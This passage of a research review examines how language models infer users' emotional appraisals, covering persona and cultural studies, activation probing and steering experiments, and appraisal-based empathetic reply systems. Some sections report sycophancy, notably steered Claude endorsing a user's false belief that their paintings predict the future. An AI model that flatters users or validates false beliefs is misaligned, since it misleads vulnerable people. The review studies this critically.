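Personas, which are instructions to answer as a certain kind of person, had mixed effects. Telling a model that it came from the United States, Mexico, Nigeria, Denmark or Japan made no detectable difference to its appraisals, but giving it a personality made a large difference. For example, all eight models judged that situations needed more effort when they played a neurotic person. Personality personas made the profiles within an emotion more varied, but in 81% of the combinations of model and persona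 they also moved the profiles further from people's. This is partly to be expected, because the human ratings came from a general sample and a very disagreeable character ought to differ from the average person.

Developers first train a model to predict text and later train it to behave as an assistant, but the uniformity seems to arise before the later stage. The researchers tested Olmo 3 7B, an open model with published versions from several stages of training, and even the earliest version they tested gave less varied profiles within each emotion than people did. The separation between emotions grew most during a middle stage with a lot of reasoning data, and assistant training had little effect on either the variation within emotions or the separation between them. The researchers suspect that the uniformity comes from the way models learn from internet text, where descriptions of an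 emotion tend to focus on its typical causes. One small model is weak evidence for that explanation, but the results suggest that making an assistant friendlier or more careful would not automatically make its profiles of guilt more varied.

### Cultural differences

In the crowd-enVENT data, Zhou and colleagues found that raters from different parts of the world differed more in their ratings of responsibility than in their ratings of familiarity or social norms. These cultural differences matter for a chatbot because an empathetic response depends heavily on whom the user holds responsible.

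*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared models given cultural personas with people from those cultures. In a survey, 598 European Americans and Latin Americans had rated how strongly they would express various emotions in four everyday situations, and the researchers gave the same survey to six models. This is only indirect evidence about appraisals, because the survey covered how people express emotions rather than how they appraise events.

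The survey separates emotions that connect people, such as friendliness and guilt, from emotions that assert the individual, such as pride and anger. Latin Americans expressed the connecting emotions more strongly, while European Americans expressed the self-asserting ones more strongly. All six models predicted that both groups would favour the connecting emotions, so they were wrong about European Americans, even though their training data contains much American text. Five of the six still made this mistake when they had to choose directly between two emotions. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that it may be related to sycophancy, because developers train models to be pleasant to users.

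The models also used a narrower range of answers than people did, effectively about three points on a six-point scale, compared with about five for people. Making the models' answers more random did not reliably bring them closer to people's. Asking about Latin Americans in English instead of Spanish did help, so a chatbot does not necessarily adapt to a culture by speaking its language.

The comparison of variety is a little unfair, however, because each model answered every question 190 times as the same unnamed American, Mexican or Chilean, while the human answers came from hundreds of different people. The most important question for this topic, whether models recognise differences in appraisal between countries, is still open. CoRE measured appraisals with participants from only one country, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues did not measure appraisals, although their participants came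 from several countries.

### A user whose guilt is unusual

Suppose Dina, the trainee who got the promotion, tells a chatbot, "I got the job and I feel guilty." People who feel guilty usually blame themselves, but Dina does not. She applied openly, thinks the manager chose fairly and is glad to have the job. She is troubled because Anna taught her most of what she knows and their friendship may not survive the promotion.

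A model that relied on the usual profile of guilt would reassure Dina that she did nothing wrong. She already knows that, so the reply would be kind but irrelevant. If it allowed for variation in guilt, it might instead ask her what the guilt is about.

*Too Categorical to be Human* raises a similar worry about users who feel guilty, but only as a possibility. None of these studies tested whether uniform appraisals lead to worse replies, so that link is an inference.

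The similarity of models' replies gives some reason to doubt it. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, compared 3,265 replies from six models with 1,290 written by people. A single template, a fixed sequence of moves such as paraphrasing the person and validating their feelings, fitted 83 to 90% of the models' replies, and 60 to 83% in a separate sample. People's replies were more varied. The sameness doesn't obviously put readers off, since they tend to rate models' replies as more empathetic than human ones, but someone who reads only one reply can't see that many others follow the same template.

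A model may also revise its first guess. The stronger models in Sun and colleagues' tests adjusted to new explanations, so Dina could probably correct the chatbot by telling it about Anna. But she would have to notice that it had misunderstood her and still feel like explaining.

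## Do appraisals affect what happens inside a language model?

Appraisals appear to affect what happens inside one small language model. When researchers changed the model's internal activity to indicate that someone else was responsible for an event, its one-word answers shifted towards anger, and the opposite change shifted them towards guilt. Appraisal theory predicts both shifts. Another study, of a much larger model, found that internal representations of emotions affect the tone and content of whole replies. Neither study tested whether a model's representation of a user's appraisal affects its reply to that user.

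A model's written list of appraisals may play no part in its answer, which may have happened when GPT-5 mini analysed the complaint about Teresa. Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, warn that a model's written reasoning is often a justification added afterwards. To find out what the answer depends on, researchers need to examine the model's internal computation.

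### Reading and changing activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called its *activations*. The model uses the last layer's activations to predict the next token. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta with about a billion parameters, has 16 layers, each producing 2,048 numbers per token.

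A *probe* is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to predict something from these activations, such as how much a writer blamed someone else. If it works on new texts, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. In *steering*, researchers change the information to see how the output changes. They do this by adding a vector, a list of numbers that represents a concept, to the activations while the model is running.

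A successful probe can be weak evidence about what happens inside a model, because a story's words alone can reveal its emotion. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tried to identify emotions in short stories without using a language model's activations. He represented each story by averaging a fixed vector for each of its words, ignoring their order. This method picked the right emotion out of twelve 41 to 51% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing, although the stories avoided naming the emotion. Stories about grief, for example, share a vocabulary even without the word "grief". Barenholtz does not extend this criticism to steering, so the steering results below are stronger evidence than the probes.

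### Locating emotion in the layers

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) used both methods on ten models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Given event descriptions from crowd-enVENT, whose writers had rated their own appraisals, each model chose one of 13 emotion labels as its next word. The models matched the writer's label at least about 40% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for human readers. Tak and colleagues kept only the matches, at least 2,700 per model, to study how a model arrives at a correct answer.

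They first trained probes to predict the emotion from the activations at each layer. Accuracy rose through the early layers and levelled off around the middle of every model. In Llama 3.2 1B, it peaked by layer 10.

They then tested whether the answer depended on those middle layers by copying activations from one description to another. Suppose the model is processing a description of guilt, and the researchers replace some of its activations with those from a description of joy. If the answer changes to "joy", the copied activations carry information that the model uses. Tak and colleagues did this separately for attention, the part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. Copying attention's output changed the answer only when they did it in a few middle layers (9 to 11 in Llama 3.2 1B). Blanking out attention in those layers also damaged the answers most, while blanking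 it out in later layers had little effect.

As a control, they asked the model for a description's first word instead of its emotion. The last layers mattered most for that question, so the model does not rely mainly on the middle layers for every question in this format.

### Changing one appraisal

Tak and colleagues next trained a separate probe for each appraisal, using the writers' ratings. Each probe yields a vector, *v*, that points toward higher ratings of that appraisal.

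These vectors overlap because the appraisals do. Events that people blame on others are usually unpleasant too, so adding the vector for other people's agency could also make an event register as more unpleasant. Tak and colleagues therefore removed whatever each vector shared with the others, then added what was left to the activations, *x*:

z = v − (the part of v that the other appraisal vectors can reproduce)

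new x = x + β × z / ‖z‖

Here ‖z‖ is the length of *z*, so dividing by it gives every appraisal vector the same length. The number β sets the strength of the push. A positive β raises the appraisal and a negative β lowers it.

Suppose each token had only two activations, the vector for unpleasantness was (1, 0) and the vector for other people's agency was (0.6, 0.8). The first number in the agency vector is the part it shares with unpleasantness. Removing it leaves (0, 0.8), and dividing by its length gives (0, 1). If the activations are (2, 1) and β is 3, they become (2, 4). This raises the agency probe's reading without changing the unpleasantness probe's.

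Tak and colleagues applied this to layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B. Raising other people's agency made "anger" a more common answer, and lowering it made "guilt" more common. Raising pleasantness produced more joy and pride, while lowering it produced more sadness, guilt and anger. They also changed the two appraisals together, with these results in the middle layers:

| | Other people's agency lowered | Other people's agency raised |
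|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness raised | More pride, but not joy | More joy |
| Pleasantness lowered | More guilt and fear, but not anger | More anger |

The combined changes are more convincing than the single ones. According to appraisal theory, agency should separate pride from joy and guilt from anger, which a crude push towards "good" or "bad" would not do. It also makes sense that fear appears alongside guilt, because if nobody else caused an event, circumstances may have.

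The effect depended on the layer. In early layers, a strong push towards pleasantness reduced joy and pride, the opposite of what the theory predicts. In late layers, pushes had much less effect, probably because the model's answer was already determined by then.

### Appraisal or emotion?

One explanation is that the model infers who was responsible and uses this to choose between anger and guilt. Tak and colleagues say that appraisals may instead only be correlated with emotions inside the model, or that emotions may influence appraisals.

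Ratings of other people's agency differ so much between anger and guilt that a probe trained on them could learn to detect those emotions instead of responsibility. Removing the overlap with other appraisals does not fix this, because any overlap with the emotions themselves remains. Steering with "other people's agency" might therefore partly be steering with "anger".

A steering result also shows what a model can be made to do, which may differ from what it normally does. Yeo and Jaidka's models could say whom John held responsible for losing the money but made little use of that information when rating his anger. Researchers might still be able to change those ratings by steering strongly enough with a responsibility vector.

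Shou and Guan address part of this problem in a study of jealousy in eight models with up to 32 billion parameters. They looked for two conditions that psychologists think produce jealousy when a person fails: someone else did better, and the failure was in something central to the person's sense of self. Anna's case has both if her career matters to her as much as it seems to. As in the earlier study, they removed what the vectors had in common before steering. They also made a vector for whether the story took place on a Tuesday or a Thursday, which should be unrelated to jealousy.

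Strengthening or weakening either real condition's vector moved the models' jealousy ratings in the expected direction, while the weekday vector had little effect, so the changes were not just a result of disturbing the activations. In Gemma 3 12B, Shou and Guan also removed a condition's vector, and the jealousy rating fell. Removing a vector is better evidence that the model normally uses it than strengthening or weakening it, because removal takes away something that was already there. But this still doesn't fully separate the conditions from jealousy, since a story in which a rival succeeds is also a more jealous story.

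Tak and colleagues measured only a single emotion word, and Shou and Guan measured only a rating from 1 to 5. Tak and colleagues also steered appraisals only in their smallest model, and only on descriptions it had already labelled correctly. This second restriction excludes the misunderstandings that matter most for empathy. For example, it would have excluded the description by the writer who felt proud of arranging her aunt's funeral if the model had answered "sadness", as all five human readers did.

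### Emotion concepts in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic studied whole replies from a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and looked for emotion concepts inside it. Their vectors represent emotions such as "angry" or "guilty". They did not study appraisal dimensions, so they have no separate vector for whom a person blames.

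They had Claude write 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotion words, without using the word or its synonyms. They averaged the activations for each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all emotions to get a vector for what was distinctive about that emotion. They then removed patterns from these vectors that also appeared in unemotional conversations.

The vectors activated on messages that did not name the emotion. For example, the anger vector activated when a user wrote that a coworker had taken credit for the user's work and been promoted for it. This is close to Anna's situation, although the user also wrote "I want to scream", which makes the emotion easy to guess.

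A better test changed only the number in a user's message about taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. Averaging word vectors could hardly produce this result, because the result depends on what the number means in context.

In another version, the user feels great after taking 8,000 mg and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was more active than for 1,000 mg, even though this user appraises the situation as relief from pain. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the activity as an assessment of the situation, not of the user's expressed feelings. Wondra's subjects similarly got angry on behalf of a student who was not angry. A chatbot should register the danger, but a high reading on an emotion vector does not show how the user sees the event.

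The 171 vectors differed mainly in how pleasant and how intense the emotions were. Other researchers have found the pleasantness pattern in other models. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, found it in Gemma 2 27B, a model without assistant training, but did not count intensity as replicated. van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found it in two smaller models. In one it was strongest before the halfway point of the model's layers and then faded, while in the other it emerged only after halfway. The middle layers that Tak and colleagues identified may therefore not be the right place to look in every model. Finding the pleasantness pattern in more models does not show whether they represent responsibility.

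### Whose emotion?

An empathetic reply involves at least two people's emotions, and a model needs some way to tell them apart. Sofroniew and colleagues used conversations that varied the user's and the assistant's emotions independently. They found one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other speaker's. The two sets were nearly unrelated, so the vector for anger in the current speaker points in quite a different direction from the vector for anger in the other speaker.

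The same vectors appeared when the researchers replaced the user and Claude with "Person 1" and "Person 2", so neither set was specific to the user or to Claude. Ben's shame should therefore show up in the set for the other speaker while Claude writes a reply to him. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that this set may also include how the present speaker might react, so it may not represent only the other person's emotion.

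To see what happens just before Claude replies, they also wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion should differ from the emotion of a suitable reply. One user has been fired after fifteen years, another complains about a useless response, and another has learned that honey never spoils. For every message, the "loving" vector was more active just before the reply than at the end of the user's text. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives a more typical example, in which the vector is active before and during a reply to someone who says everything is terrible.

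The activity just before the reply predicted the emotions in the reply's first 20 tokens better (a correlation of .87) than the activity at the end of the user's message did (.59). The reply's emotional tone seems to be partly set before the first word. But if the "loving" vector rises for both a fired employee and a fact about honey, it looks more like a general tendency toward warmth than a response to what the event means to the user.

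A pair of messages about a wedding anniversary party provides better evidence of sensitivity to the user's circumstances. The messages are identical except for one word, so that one describes the marriage as "really hard" lately and the other as "really good". The "happy" vector was much more active before the reply to the "really good" message. This shows that the state of the marriage affects activity inside the model by the time the reply begins, but Sofroniew and colleagues did not change that information inside the model to check whether the advice changed with it.

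### More warmth, more agreement

The vectors did affect other replies. In tests of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users inappropriately, strengthening the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made Claude more sycophantic, while weakening these vectors made it less sycophantic but harsher. Strengthening "angry", "afraid" or "desperate" also made it harsher.

One user in these tests believes their paintings predict the future and is now scared to paint disasters. Without steering, Claude politely suggests coincidence, asks how many paintings did not come true, and says the fear is worth addressing. With the "loving" vector strengthened, Claude tells the user to stop fearing their "gift" and to paint joy and healing instead. With the same vector weakened, Claude rejects the belief more bluntly and leaves out the sympathy. With "calm" weakened, Claude swears at the user and demands that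 they see a psychiatrist immediately.

In the "loving" reply, Claude responds to the user's appraisal but accepts the false belief that the paintings predict events. It then tries to reappraise this as good instead of threatening. More warmth made the reply sound kinder without improving Claude's understanding of the user. Training a model to be warm carries the same risk.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these effects "functional emotions" and say that the effects do not imply subjective experience. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) questions even the comparison with emotions, because the vectors change the output without the shifts in attention, decision speed and motivation that emotions cause in living things. The steering results do not depend on whether the comparison is right.

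### From an appraisal to a reply

The two main studies make it plausible that an appraisal could influence a model's reply, but they don't establish it, because they concern different emotions. Tak and colleagues changed an appraisal, and the model named a different emotion for the person in the description. Sofroniew and colleagues got a different reply by changing an emotion that is closer to the assistant's. The "loving" vector comes from the stories, and vectors from the stories resemble those for the present speaker more than those for the other person. A model could therefore represent Ben's self-blame correctly and still base its reply on a standard mixture of warmth and calm.

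Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, come closer to supplying the missing link because they steered full replies to people seeking support. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and made separate vectors for acknowledging the person's feelings, expressing an understanding of the situation, and asking about it. A trained classifier scored the replies on each quality from 0 to 2.

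Strengthening a vector usually raised the matching score, but it also changed the others. In Llama 3.1 8B, strengthening the vector for questions raised the score for questions from 0.15 to 0.72 and lowered the score for acknowledging feelings by about 0.23. The result is less certain for expressing understanding, the quality closest to appraisals. The classifier's score rose from 0.46 to 0.78, but a model judge's ratings showed almost no change, partly because its ratings of the original replies were already near the maximum. Ha and colleagues did not ask the people who wrote the posts whether the replies showed a correct understanding of them. The vectors change how much understanding a reply expresses, and a reply could express more understanding but still blame the wrong person.

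An experiment that linked a user's appraisal to the reply could combine parts of all these studies:

1. Collect messages from people who have rated their own appraisals. Choose pairs with the same emotion but different agency, such as anger at oneself and anger at a manager, so that the vector for agency is not just a vector for anger.
2. Find that vector where the model represents the other speaker, since the user's appraisal is the one that matters.
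3. Change it only while the model processes the user's message, then let the model write a full reply without further steering.
4. Repeat the test with an unrelated vector of the same length, and with the agency vector removed.
5. Have people who do not know which reply is which judge whom it treats as responsible, how warm it is and whether it makes sense.

The last check is necessary because steering can ruin the text. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three blind raters agreed that steering along a line from joy to anger changed the tone as intended, but steering towards anger turned the output into garbled profanity.

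For Ben's message, increasing the vector for other people's agency should shift the reply's focus from his self-doubt to his manager's decision, while its warmth stays about the same. If the model's output then describes Ben as blaming his manager but the reply doesn't change, the model represents his appraisal without using it to form the reply. The most useful cases would be those where the model gets the user's appraisal wrong. Researchers could then set the vector to match the user's own rating and ask the user whether the original or the adjusted reply fits better.

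## How can inferred appraisals guide a model's reply?

A model can use inferred appraisals to decide what its reply should address, such as Anna's complaint against her manager or Ben's disappointment in himself. Several research groups have built systems that work out something like the user's appraisals before replying, and these systems usually score higher than the models they started from. It is unclear how much the appraisals contribute to the higher scores, because the systems also get more reasoning, more examples or more training.

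### From the message to the reply

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EmoLLM*, give the most detailed version of the sequence. Their model works through six steps:

1. Facts: what has happened?
2. Needs: what does the user want or need?
3. Appraisals: what do the facts mean for the user, given those needs?
4. Emotion: what does the user probably feel as a result?
5. Strategy: what should the reply try to do?
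6. Reply.

Suppose Anna and Ben both write, "They gave the promotion to someone I trained," and each adds a line. Anna adds, "My manager told me in March that the job was mine." Ben adds, "Honestly, she deserved it. I've been coasting for years."

| Step | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Her trainee got a job that her manager had promised her | His trainee got the job, and he says he has been coasting |
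| Needs | Recognition, and a manager who keeps his word | To feel good at his work again |
| Appraisals | The manager is responsible, the decision was unfair, and she can still protest | He is responsible, the decision was fair, and he cannot undo it |
| Emotion | Anger | Shame |
| Strategy | Acknowledge the broken promise, then ask whether she wants to act on it | Acknowledge how he sees himself, leave the manager out of it, and ask what he wants from his work |

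A reply to Anna could be: "He told you the job was yours and then gave it to someone you had trained. I can see why you're angry. Do you want to work out what to say to him, or would you rather just talk about it for now?"

A model could reply to Ben, "It hurts to watch someone you trained move ahead of you, and it sounds like you're being hard on yourself about the last few years. What would you like to be doing at work that you aren't doing now?"

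If the model swapped the two replies, both would fail. It would tell Anna she had been too hard on herself, though she never suggested she was at fault, and it would offer to help Ben confront a manager he agrees with.

### What one label leaves out

If the model instead skips the appraisals and labels both users "upset", it has no basis for answering them differently, and both might receive this reply: "I'm so sorry. That must be really upsetting, especially after all the work you put into training them. Your feelings are completely valid, and I'm here if you want to talk."

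Anna would probably find this pleasant but vague. Ben might find it slightly worse than vague, because mentioning all his work hints that he deserved the job. The reply also resembles the template that Gueorguieva and colleagues found in older and newer models from three families.

A more precise label, such as "angry" or "ashamed", would still leave out the reason for the emotion. Someone who shouted at the trainee after hearing the news could be as ashamed as Ben, but a question about career goals would make little sense to them. Another angry user might believe that protesting is hopeless, in which case an offer to plan a complaint would be of little use.

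Some systems nevertheless choose an emotion label first. *Following the Trace* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes TRACE, in which GPT-4o picks one of the psychologist Paul Ekman's six basic emotions, analyses its cause, chooses a strategy and then writes the reply. The six include anger but not shame or relief, so TRACE would probably label Ben sad. Analysing the cause could still recover his self-blame from the conversation. *Empathy-R1* (2025), which draws on appraisal theory, also starts with emotion and context, then turns to causes and beliefs.

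In pairwise comparisons, GPT-4o rated TRACE's replies as more empathetic than its own ordinary replies 80% of the time. The experiment that removed TRACE's steps one by one measured only how varied the wording was, so it does not show whether knowing the cause made the replies more empathetic. Removing the analysis of causes hardly changed the variety of wording.

### Early prompts

*Chain of Empathy* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to make a model reason about feelings before replying. It used four prompts for GPT-3.5, each modelled on a school of psychotherapy. All four had the model find words that express the person's emotion, then consider what in the person or the situation led to it. The next step varied by prompt. The one modelled on cognitive behavioural therapy had the model look for negative patterns of thought, for example, while another had it look for the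 cause of the person's dissatisfaction.

Lee and colleagues tested the prompts on 1,480 Reddit posts about mental health. For each post, the model chose whether to react with emotion, explore the person's feelings with questions, or interpret what the person was going through. Its choice counted as correct if it matched the strategy a Reddit user had used in reply.

The model chose the correct strategy 34.0% of the time with the plain prompt and between 31.9% and 33.6% of the time with the four therapy prompts. Guessing would score about 33%, so by this measure no prompt did much better than chance. The therapy prompts did change which strategies the model chose. With the plain prompt it never correctly chose interpretation, while with the cognitive behavioural prompt it did so for 26% of the posts where interpretation was the answer.

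The scores are poor partly because of the reference replies used for comparison. For a frightened girl whose parents had fought violently, the reference was a Reddit reply that said "Everything is wrong with people." A model's failure to imitate that reply would not have harmed her. Lee and colleagues did not ask potential recipients what they thought of the replies.

### Learning from example replies

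Hu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *APTNESS*, gave the model examples to work from. They started with 23 kinds of emotion and had ChatGPT list factors that could cause each one, then situations in which those factors arise, then short conversations with an empathetic reply. This produced 9,663 conversations. APTNESS uses them in four steps:

1. The model drafts a reply.
2. A search program finds replies in the database that resemble the draft.
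3. A second component predicts which support strategies would suit the conversation, such as validating emotions or offering hope.
4. The model writes a new reply using the draft, the examples and the strategies.

Hu and colleagues tested the examples with and without the strategies, which makes it possible to separate the two. GPT-4 scored empathy from 1 to 7 on 30 short conversations and 10 long ones:

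| Model and conversations | Plain reply | With examples | With examples and strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, short | 5.56 | 6.08 | 6.22 |
| Llama 2 7B, long | 6.06 | 6.45 | 6.50 |
| Llama 3 8B, short | 5.72 | 6.22 | 6.28 |
| Llama 3 8B, long | 5.99 | 6.17 | 6.44 |
| ChatGPT, short | 5.20 | 5.94 | 6.19 |
| ChatGPT, long | 5.43 | 6.08 | 5.85 |

On average, the examples added 0.50 points and the strategies another 0.09. The strategies made one of the six scores worse. Hu and colleagues attribute this to ChatGPT having to predict its own strategies without special training.

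The experiment does not show that appraisals caused the 0.50 gain, because Hu and colleagues did not compare their database with an equally large collection of good replies written without appraisal theory. The model also got a second attempt at the reply when it received the examples, and it might have improved by revising its draft without them. The database applies appraisal theory only by listing factors and situations for each emotion, and does not record whom a person blames or what they think they can do.

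A more basic problem is that APTNESS searches for replies similar to the model's draft, not for people with appraisals similar to the user's. If the model misreads Ben and drafts an indignant reply, the search will return more indignant replies, which reinforce the mistake.

However, when Llama 3 8B used the examples on the short conversations, GPT-4's score for the quality of its suggestions fell from 3.87 to 2.13. Hu and colleagues suggest that the examples made the replies less preachy. That may help someone who wants to be heard, but less so someone like Anna, who may want to plan an appeal.

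### When the model plays the person with the emotion

Appraisals can also guide replies by giving a character emotions of its own. *An appraisal-based chain-of-emotion architecture for affective language model game agents* (Croissant, Frister et al., 2024) presents a small video game in which the player meets Chibitea, a long-term partner played by GPT-3.5, in a café to break up. In the appraisal version, the model first describes how Chibitea feels and why, given the situation and Chibitea's personality. The game stores this description and uses it with all the earlier ones to generate Chibitea's next line.

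Thirty people played this version and two others, one in which the model remembered the conversation but did not describe any feelings, and one in which it remembered nothing. Players rated 12 statements and questions, and three showed a significant difference. Players found the appraisal version's reactions more natural than the memory version's (5.71 against 4.89) and thought Chibitea more sensitive to others' feelings (6.25 against 5.39). On the third, whether Chibitea reacted to what they typed, the appraisal version clearly outscored only the version without memory.

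With 12 tests, one such result could easily appear by chance, and none of the three would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. Unlike the others, the appraisal version also made an extra call to the model before every line. The prompt for that call did not mention goals, blame or coping, so any request to stop and describe the character's feelings might have worked just as well.

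The CAPE dataset applies appraisal theory more thoroughly, again to the speakers' own emotions. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, created these Chinese conversations from personal and situational factors. GPT-4 Turbo wrote each one in two stages:

1. Each of two speakers gets a personality, goals for achievement and friendship, and one of 89 ways of seeing the situation. GPT-4 Turbo adds beliefs and knowledge to match.
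2. Before each line, GPT-4 Turbo appraises the conversation from that speaker's point of view. It uses Smith and Ellsworth's six dimensions, then chooses one of their 15 emotions and writes a line that expresses it.

In one example, a critical and ambitious speaker finds a chat about films unpleasant, becomes bored and says so. The reply is believable but hardly empathetic. A model trained on CAPE would learn to speak as Ben might when he feels ashamed, but not necessarily how to answer him. Such a model might make a better user simulator, a language model that plays the user when researchers train or test another model.

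After human editing, the dataset has 2,848 conversations. Liu and colleagues trained GLM-4-9B, a Chinese model, on these conversations to predict the next speaker's emotion, which raised its accuracy from 12% to 36%. The best of the larger models, which saw only four examples, reached 27%. Emohaa, a model built for emotional support, did relatively badly at predicting the next line. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between expressing emotions and responding to someone else's.

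They also generated conversations without the appraisal step. Human raters' average score for how well the emotions suited the setting fell from 4.77 to 3.89 out of 5. The "correctness" score fell further, from 1.00 to 0.50, but this matters less because it only records whether the emotion is one of the 15 allowed. Removing beliefs and knowledge but keeping the appraisals lowered the score for the emotions' fit almost as much, to 3.97, so the improvement may come partly from more detailed instructions in general.

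### The appraisal graph in EmoLLM

EmoLLM turns the attention back to the user. Zhang and colleagues call their sequence of steps an Appraisal Reasoning Graph, and they specify which steps depend on which. Facts and needs determine appraisals, appraisals determine emotion, and all four together determine the strategy. Written as probabilities, with each step represented by its first letter:

P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(F | conversation) × P(N | conversation) × P(A | F, N) × P(E | A) × P(S | F, N, A, E) × P(reply | conversation, F, N, A, E, S)

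Σ adds up the results for every possible combination of facts, needs, appraisals, emotion and strategy. The term P(E | A) is the most distinctive because it makes the emotion depend only on the appraisals, as appraisal theory suggests.

From Ben's first message alone, the model might assign equal probabilities to Ben blaming himself and blaming his manager. If self-blame leads to shame with a probability of 0.8 and to anger with a probability of 0.1 (these numbers are invented), and blaming the manager reverses these figures, the probability of shame is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. The probability of anger is the same, so the best strategy is to ask. If Ben's second line raises the probability of self-blame to 0.9, the probability of shame rises to 0.73 and that of anger falls to 0.17.

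In the formula, the appraisals depend on the conversation only through facts and needs, even though Ben states an appraisal outright when he says that his trainee deserved the job. This matters little in practice, because the model writes its reasoning as ordinary text with the whole conversation in its context. But for the same reason, nothing forces the model to follow the graph. It could pick "shame" directly from Ben's words and then write appraisals that fit.

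### Two stages of training

Zhang and colleagues started with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. In the first stage, they taught it the format by training it on 1,300 emotional support conversations, to which they added short notes about facts, needs, appraisals and emotions. The notes drew on a database of common-sense knowledge about feelings. Then GPT-5 mini wrote examples of the full reasoning, followed by a reply, for a tenth of the training material, which came from EmpatheticDialogues, technical support, medical consultations and reviews of machine-learning papers. GPT-5 mini also marked the messages that needed no written reasoning.

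The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several responses and learns to favour those that score well. GPT-5 mini played the user in conversations of up to eight turns. At each turn, EmoLLM wrote four candidate replies. It then took the user's role and predicted how each reply would change the user's needs, appraisals and emotion. Zhang and colleagues call this "reverse-perspective reasoning".

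In one of their examples, a user has a project due tomorrow, and a manager has just asked for another revision tonight. The user feels like shutting down and does not know where to start. One candidate reply suggests breaking the revision into parts, making a checklist and finishing one section at a time. Taking the user's perspective, the model predicts that this advice assumes the user feels able to organise the work, and may add to the pressure. It therefore chooses to acknowledge the strain and suggest one small step. The appraisal that matters here is coping potential, because the checklist is sensible advice for someone who thinks they can manage, and this user doesn't.

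GPT-5 mini also acted as the judge that scored the candidates. A conversation's total score has this form:

score = sum over turns of (a × reliability + b × reasoning quality + c × predicted change − d × overthinking) + e × emotional improvement

The letters *a* to *e* are weights. Reliability covers whether the reply is factual and consistent with the conversation. Overthinking is a penalty for elaborate reasoning about simple messages. Emotional improvement compares the user's predicted emotional state at the end with that at the start.

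The judge scores the predicted change on whether it is plausible, consistent with the conversation and in line with the chosen strategy. The score does not depend on whether the prediction comes true, even though the simulated user is about to answer. A prediction that a reply will leave Ben feeling worse could be plausible, and it would lose points mainly if the strategy had been to comfort him. Favouring helpful replies therefore depends largely on the score for emotional improvement.

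EmoLLM can also predict several steps ahead. Zhang and colleagues prove that looking only *n* steps ahead misses at most γⁿ / (1 − γ) times the largest possible reward, where γ is the weight of each later step relative to the one before it. If γ is 0.5, this limit falls from 1 with one step to 0.25 with three. The theorem covers only the reward missed by stopping early. It does not cover mistakes in the model's predictions, which build up with each step. In the experiments, three steps worked better than one, and using more than three improved results little.

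Once trained, EmoLLM no longer predicts the user's reaction, and it seems to write out its appraisals only sometimes. On EmpatheticDialogues scenarios, it averaged 115 tokens per turn, versus 92 for the original model. A full analysis of Ben's message would take more than the extra 23 tokens, so unless its replies became much shorter, EmoLLM must often skip or shorten the analysis. Much of the appraisals' influence may therefore come through training.

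### How much did the graph help?

Zhang and colleagues tested EmoLLM on 100 scenarios from each of the four sources. These are the results for EmpatheticDialogues. Success is the share of conversations in which a model judge found that the user's distress was satisfactorily resolved. Empathic appropriateness is the judge's 1-to-5 rating of how well replies acknowledged the user's feelings and offered suitable support.

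| Version | Success | Empathic appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 88.7% | 3.84 |
| Appraisal prompt, no training | 91.0% | 4.10 |
| ICL-AIF, a prompting method without appraisals | 91.3% | 4.24 |
| Full EmoLLM | 92.1% | 4.92 |
| EmoLLM without the graph | 86.4% | 4.57 |
| EmoLLM without the first training stage | 90.2% | 4.79 |
| EmoLLM without the reward for predicted change | 87.2% | 4.67 |

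The 3.4-point difference in success rate between the original model and the full system could be chance. With 100 scenarios and a rate near 90%, the margin of error is about six points in either direction, and averaging three runs, as Zhang and colleagues did, reduces it only somewhat.

The appropriateness ratings differ more. The full system scored 1.08 points higher than the original model, and the version without the graph scored 0.73 points higher, so about two thirds of the improvement did not depend on the graph. Removing the graph lowered appropriateness in all four kinds of conversation, by 0.27 to 0.42 points, so the graph probably contributes something within this system.

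That contribution may not come from the appraisals. Removing the graph also removes the facts, needs, emotion and strategy, which leaves the model little reason to think before replying. A more informative test would have removed only the appraisals. It is also hard to explain why the version without the graph succeeds less often than the untrained model but sounds considerably more empathetic. This may be due to chance, or the rewards, which include one for the quality of the graph, may have worked badly without it.

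Without any training, a prompt telling Qwen3-8B to follow the graph raised appropriateness by 0.26, while ICL-AIF raised it by 0.40. ICL-AIF, which other researchers developed for bargaining, has models role-play the conversation while another model gives feedback. It scored slightly higher than the appraisal prompt on both measures in all four kinds of conversation. The rounds of feedback give ICL-AIF more chances to improve a reply, so the comparison isn't fair, but it shows that a model can get the same benefit without any mention of appraisals.

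Differences of about a tenth of a point may also be meaningless. Another method in the study lowered appropriateness from 3.84 to 3.72, even though it generated several replies and kept the one a model judge rated highest, which should raise the scores.

The first training stage had a side effect that a developer should know about. It made the model less accurate on facts:

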